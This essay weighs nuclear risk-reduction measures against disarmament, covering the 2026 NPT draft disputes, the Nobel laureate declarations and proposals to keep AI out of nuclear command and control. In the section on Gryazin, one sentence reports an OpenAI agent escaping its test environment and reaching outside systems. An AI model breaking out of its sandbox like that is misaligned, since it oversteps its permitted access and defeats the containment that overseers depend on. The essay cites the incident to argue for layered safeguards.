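The historical record offers little support for either side. Moscow and Washington opened their hotline in 1963, but nuclear arsenals were still close to their Cold War peak in 1985, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). By Nye's figures, arsenals then fell by about three-quarters. The hotline evidently did not prevent deep cuts, but they began more than 20 years after it opened, and the end of the Cold War explains them better than the hotline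 does.

### How much delay would cancel the benefit

The dispute depends on how much a safeguard lowers the annual risk of nuclear war and how long it delays elimination. If the annual risk is small and constant, the total risk is roughly that risk multiplied by the number of years it lasts. A safeguard that also causes a delay therefore breaks even when:

delay = years until elimination × (share of risk removed ÷ share of risk remaining)

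The table assumes that elimination would otherwise take 30 years and that no risk would remain afterwards.

| Cut in the annual risk | Delay that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|
| 2% | About 7 months |
| 10% | About 3 years and 4 months |
| 50% | 30 years |

A small improvement can therefore do more harm than good if it delays abolition even briefly. A filter for radar tracks seems very unlikely to cause a seven-month delay on its own, but a large programme that led several governments to believe launch on warning had become safe might delay abolition by years.

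The case for safeguards is stronger if a disarmed world would still carry some risk of rearmament and war, because delaying disarmament then does less harm. If governments were never going to disarm, safeguards cannot delay disarmament, and any real reduction in risk is a gain.

### The case against risk reduction as a framework

*The false promise of nuclear risk reduction* (Pelopidas and Egeland, International Affairs, 2024) makes the most developed argument against relying on risk reduction. It criticises the idea that governments that disagree about abolition should focus on their shared interest in avoiding nuclear use and pursue it by identifying dangerous scenarios and blocking them one at a time. Pelopidas and Egeland summarise their three objections in *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us* on OUPblog.

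They first argue that nobody can have the knowledge and foresight needed to analyse nuclear risk properly, because governments keep so much secret and events depend so heavily on chance. Their article draws on two theories of accidents. In a "normal" accident, small faults combine in a complex system in ways nobody planned for. In an "epistemic" accident, the system fails because its designers were wrong about something. The 1983 false alarm, in which Soviet satellites registered sunlight as missiles, is a good example of an epistemic accident.

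This objection is much stronger against some claims than others. Nobody can show that AI has cut the risk of nuclear war by a tenth, so the figures in the table above can only show what someone would have to believe. But engineers did not need to know the overall risk in 1980 to see that an error check on the warning messages would make a false alarm less likely. They would still have had to consider possible side effects, such as officers trusting a more reliable system too much.

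Pelopidas and Egeland also argue that thinking in terms of risk encourages overconfidence. Looking at Thomas Schelling's work in particular, they find that leading thinkers of the risk reduction school consistently underestimated the chance of disaster and placed too much faith in leaders' ability to stay in control. Their argument is a fair warning about any tool that gives a president a precise probability of escalation. A review that tries to make a system fail should reduce overconfidence, as long as officials learn about the failures.

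Their third objection is that the framework can justify opposite policies. Governments and experts have used it to argue for deep cuts in arsenals, and for new nuclear weapons and a return to explosive testing. Because nobody can measure the risks, risk analysis cannot show who is right. Decision support has the same problem. One official could cite a better warning system as a reason to wait for radar confirmation, and another could cite it as a reason to keep silo missiles ready to launch.

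Deterrence also limits how far a government will go in reducing risk. Schelling argued that a nuclear threat can be believable even when carrying it out would be suicidal, because leaders might lose control of a crisis. Pelopidas and Egeland conclude that deterrence needs "threats that leave something to chance", especially when a state promises to defend its allies with nuclear weapons. A government that depends on such threats has a reason to preserve some danger. But a faulty chip that nobody knows about deters no one, so even a firm believer in deterrence can want to find and fix such faults.

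The two accept that individual safety measures, such as electronic locks on warheads, crisis communications and changes in doctrine, can be worthwhile and may reduce risk. They advise people who want hotlines or lower alert levels to argue for them directly, from a moral commitment or a general ethic of restraint, and to avoid a debate about risks that nobody can measure.

Moral arguments can also support opposite policies, since defenders of deterrence appeal to a government's duty to protect its people. The advice is still useful to an official who has to approve an AI system, because a technician can test whether a program detects failing sensors, whereas supporters of almost any programme could claim that it reduces nuclear risk.

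### The wording dispute at the 2026 NPT conference

The 2026 NPT review conference ended without an agreed document, but the drafts show what governments were willing to accept. The table compares earlier and later wording, as reported by Sethi and Samudra, Flatoff and Kimball, and Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| What would be catastrophic | "Any use" of nuclear weapons | "Nuclear war" |
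| Purpose of risk reduction | A measure that would eventually lead to elimination | "Strategic risk reduction" |
| Alert levels | "Lowest feasible levels of alert" | No mention; states should "explore voluntary measures" |
| American and Russian arsenals | Keep to the limits of New START, which has expired | No mention; "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions" |

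The words "any use" cover firing a single small weapon at troops on a battlefield, which "nuclear war" might not. The parties to the treaty had accepted "any use" in 2010. According to a United Nations transcript, Japan welcomed the phrase when it appeared in the draft. Mexico said the change would "trivialise the use of nuclear weapons", and pointed out that the world knows their effects from two bombs and thousands of tests, not from a nuclear war. Progressive Hub's *Tragedy and Potential* reports that Ray Acheson, of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, also objected, writing that the drafters had "distorted" the humanitarian language.

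Sethi and Samudra conclude that the final wording made some nuclear use implicitly acceptable. Their conclusion goes further than the text supports, because calling a nuclear war catastrophic does not make a smaller attack acceptable. But dropping a phrase that governments had already agreed on does weaken it. The conference president was also shortening the document, and by Elbahtimy's count a single revision cut it from 93 operative paragraphs to 45. That may explain some deletions, but it hardly explains why this phrase was replaced.

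The New Agenda Coalition objected to "strategic risk reduction" as a "speculative approach" that would let nuclear-weapon states attach more conditions to disarmament. It did not want disarmament to wait for strategic stability, which usually means a balance in which no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first or to build up its forces. The nuclear-weapon states do much to determine whether such a balance exists, so making disarmament depend on it could let them keep postponing their own obligation.

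In its statement of 30 April, the New Agenda Coalition (2026) supported measures to reduce risk. It asked nuclear-weapon states to take their weapons off high alert as an interim step, remove shorter-range weapons from their deployment sites, and keep AI in nuclear command under human control. It called the argument that disarmament must wait for better security conditions "unconvincing", and contrary to history and the treaty.

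On 21 May the United States, Britain and France called for strategic stability talks among all five nuclear-weapon states, to make their forces more transparent to one another and agree on "concrete risk reduction measures". On this view, rivals need to understand each other's forces before they can safely reduce them. The American delegation had opened the conference by criticising China's nuclear build-up.

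China had already said it had "no interest" in such talks. Its delegate called the proposal an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others. At the close of the conference, China also said that arms control does not operate "in a vacuum", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Russia and China wanted the United States to consider Russia's proposal to respect the New START limits for another year.

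Tension hinders agreement but doesn't make it impossible. Chatham House cites the 1985 review conference, where the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to reach consensus although their arsenals were near their peak. They agreed on a document, not on disarmament, so the example supports only part of the New Agenda Coalition's case.

The deletion of the measure to lower alert levels is the best evidence in these drafts for the abolitionists' suspicion. A government that wanted to gain time for disarmament would have a strong reason to keep it, because lower alert levels give leaders more time in a crisis. Elbahtimy thinks many of the changes were meant to head off objections from nuclear-armed states, and Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments. The last draft included more on crisis communications and contacts between militaries, but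 it made such measures voluntary.

These governments may have believed that deterrence required weapons on high alert, rather than wanting to avoid disarmament. Either way, the resulting document had weaker commitments on both safety and disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) reports that in June the conference president, Do Hung Viet, suggested that the "growing attractiveness" of nuclear weapons was seriously affecting efforts to reduce risk. If he is right, belief in the value of nuclear weapons can hold back safety measures as well as disarmament.

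### The Chicago and Rome declarations

Two declarations by Nobel laureates combine prevention and elimination but emphasise them differently. The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) brought together about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts in Chicago in July 2025. In their declaration on preventing nuclear war, they accepted that fear of such a war had helped preserve some stability, but called permanent dependence on fear a reckless gamble.

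Most of their proposals would apply while nuclear weapons still exist. They asked for a successor to New START, more secure communication lines, better human control over nuclear command, and more time to judge whether information is reliable and a decision is wise. They also wanted at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons, which would end the American president's sole authority. They wrote that only eliminating nuclear weapons would end the risk, and they presented their proposals as support for that longer effort.

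The second assembly met near Rome in July 2026, with more than 200 participants. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that the participants included AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), puts more weight on elimination. It calls for negotiations leading to the verifiable and irreversible elimination of nuclear weapons "within an agreed and time-bound framework", but proposes no date.

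On AI, the laureates in Chicago had asked for dialogue and human control. The participants in Rome asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. They did not define "reckless", so a government could sign such a treaty and argue that its own warning software had been integrated carefully.

The Rome Declaration also contains much of the prevention programme, including lower alert levels, longer decision times, fail-safe reviews and a move away from launch on warning. It asks nuclear-armed states to "strengthen strategic stability". Two months earlier, the New Agenda Coalition had refused to make disarmament wait for that condition. The two positions are compatible, because a government can work for stability without making disarmament depend on it.

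### A firewall around nuclear command

Some campaigners for abolition want to keep AI out of nuclear command entirely. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a doctors' organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, took part in the Rome assembly. IPPNW's *Nuclear Weapons and AI* calls on all nine nuclear-armed states not to integrate AI into nuclear command and control, and describes a permanent "firewall" between the two. The physicians want this separation while the world works towards abolition through the TPNW.

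Supporters of a complete firewall between AI and nuclear weapons systems argue that the world has survived false alarms through luck and people's willingness to disregard protocol, and that AI would speed up war and leave leaders less time. These are strong reasons to keep a machine from deciding on a launch, but weaker reasons to forbid software that detects a failing sensor, since a person still decides and may have better information. Missile warning systems already use rule-based AI, so a complete firewall would mean removing existing software as well as refusing new tools.

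An abolitionist might accept losing a useful check in exchange for a simple rule that leaves no room for gradual expansion. Someone who puts prevention first would want to know whether the rule made a mistaken launch more likely in the meantime.

The TPNW's members have taken a less absolute position. At their conference in December 2026, they warned that AI in nuclear command and early warning could increase the danger, and they asked for human control. They also declared it "imperative" to end reliance on nuclear weapons immediately, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel.

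In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin responds to the worry that safety will replace disarmament by calling risk reduction "not an alternative to disarmament, but an immediate means of reducing danger" while negotiations are blocked. Governments can eventually eliminate their nuclear stockpiles, but they will still need ways to manage AI, which is already part of intelligence work, military planning and cyber operations. A treaty would also take time. Meanwhile, states could share their principles for human control, announce exercises that involve autonomous systems, and agree on how to communicate after an AI-related incident.

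Gryazin agrees with the physicians that promises about how AI will behave are not enough. One reason is a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. The incident supports the case for several barriers between AI tools and any function they shouldn't have access to, though it doesn't show that a language model could break into nuclear command.

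Gryazin is right that hotlines and lower alert levels do not in themselves prevent disarmament. Governments may still use such measures as a substitute for disarmament, and negotiations could stay blocked for decades. But refusing the measures would not obviously speed it up. South Africa, the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up, did so mainly because its politics and security had changed, not because its arsenal seemed prone to accidents.

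### Three measures compared

The effect on disarmament depends on the safety measure. The table compares using AI to check for false alarms, lowering alert levels and banning AI from launch systems.

| Measure | Does it lower the present risk? | Does it depend on keeping the weapons? | Does it make later reductions easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI check on false alarms | Probably a little, if leaders use it to verify and not to launch sooner | Largely, because its main nuclear use is to inform a decision to retaliate | It could make them easier or harder |
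| Lower alert levels | Yes, especially for states with submarines safely at sea | No, it also suits an arsenal on its way to zero | Probably yes |
| Ban on AI in launch systems | A little now, and perhaps more as AI spreads | No, though it has a purpose only while they exist | Slightly, unless it replaces talks on reductions |

Those who put prevention first consider the AI check worth having if it passes its tests and leaves independent sensors and human judgement in place. Abolitionists worry that a government will cite it as a reason to keep silo missiles ready for launch. Both sides could watch how the government changes its launch plans. If it installs the software and then requires radar confirmation or takes some missiles off alert, the check has supported restraint. If it shortens the time to launch, or cites the software when refusing to lower alert levels, the abolitionists' fear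 was justified. Putting an expiry date on the software's approval would give officials a set time to review these effects.

Lower alert levels have the widest support. The New Agenda Coalition, the participants in Rome and Gryazin all ask for them, and Pelopidas and Egeland say they are worth demanding directly. Lower alert levels would make later reductions easier, because a warhead stored away from its missile is already partway to being dismantled, and inspectors would gain experience checking storage sites. Supporters of elimination might still worry that governments will store their warheads and stop there.

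Most opponents of lowering alert levels also want to prevent nuclear war, but they think a quick response deters better or fear that countries would race to restore alert in a crisis. The debate is therefore largely about deterrence, and someone can support lower alert levels without deciding whether nuclear weapons should eventually be eliminated.

A ban on AI in launch systems would have less effect now, because most nuclear-armed governments that have spoken on this say that people control the decision. Russia opposed a paragraph on human control at the NPT conference, yet it wrote in its own report to the conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in nuclear weapons matters, according to the Arms Control Association. A treaty could make such statements binding and discourage a later government from automating a nuclear threat. For abolitionists, the treaty should state that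 human control does not make nuclear use legitimate. The 2025 UN resolution offers a model because it demands human control until nuclear weapons no longer exist.

The ban's scope also determines whether it is compatible with the AI check. The physicians' version would forbid both. Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, suggests a narrower version in which AI that assists early warning would stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and governments would not use AI to choose nuclear targets in war plans or during a war. Software could then flag an alarm as possibly false, but it would have no role in the launch order or the list of strike options.

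Governments could keep safety measures from replacing disarmament by negotiating the two together. In *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), the Arms Control Association's statement to the TPNW conference, Libby Flatoff told the treaty's members that the treaty alone was not an adequate response to nuclear dangers. She asked them to press for a freeze on nuclear forces, talks on reductions, and technical talks among the five nuclear-weapon states on reducing the risks of AI.

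Kimball's version of the freeze would cover long-range missile launchers and bombers. By his count, Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800, China has about 550, including silos that are still empty, and Britain and France together have about 96. China would have a reason to refuse, because the freeze would keep its force smaller than those of Russia and the United States. But satellites could verify most of the freeze, while they could not do the same for a promise about software. A government that accepted the freeze also could not use safer warning systems to justify a larger arsenal.
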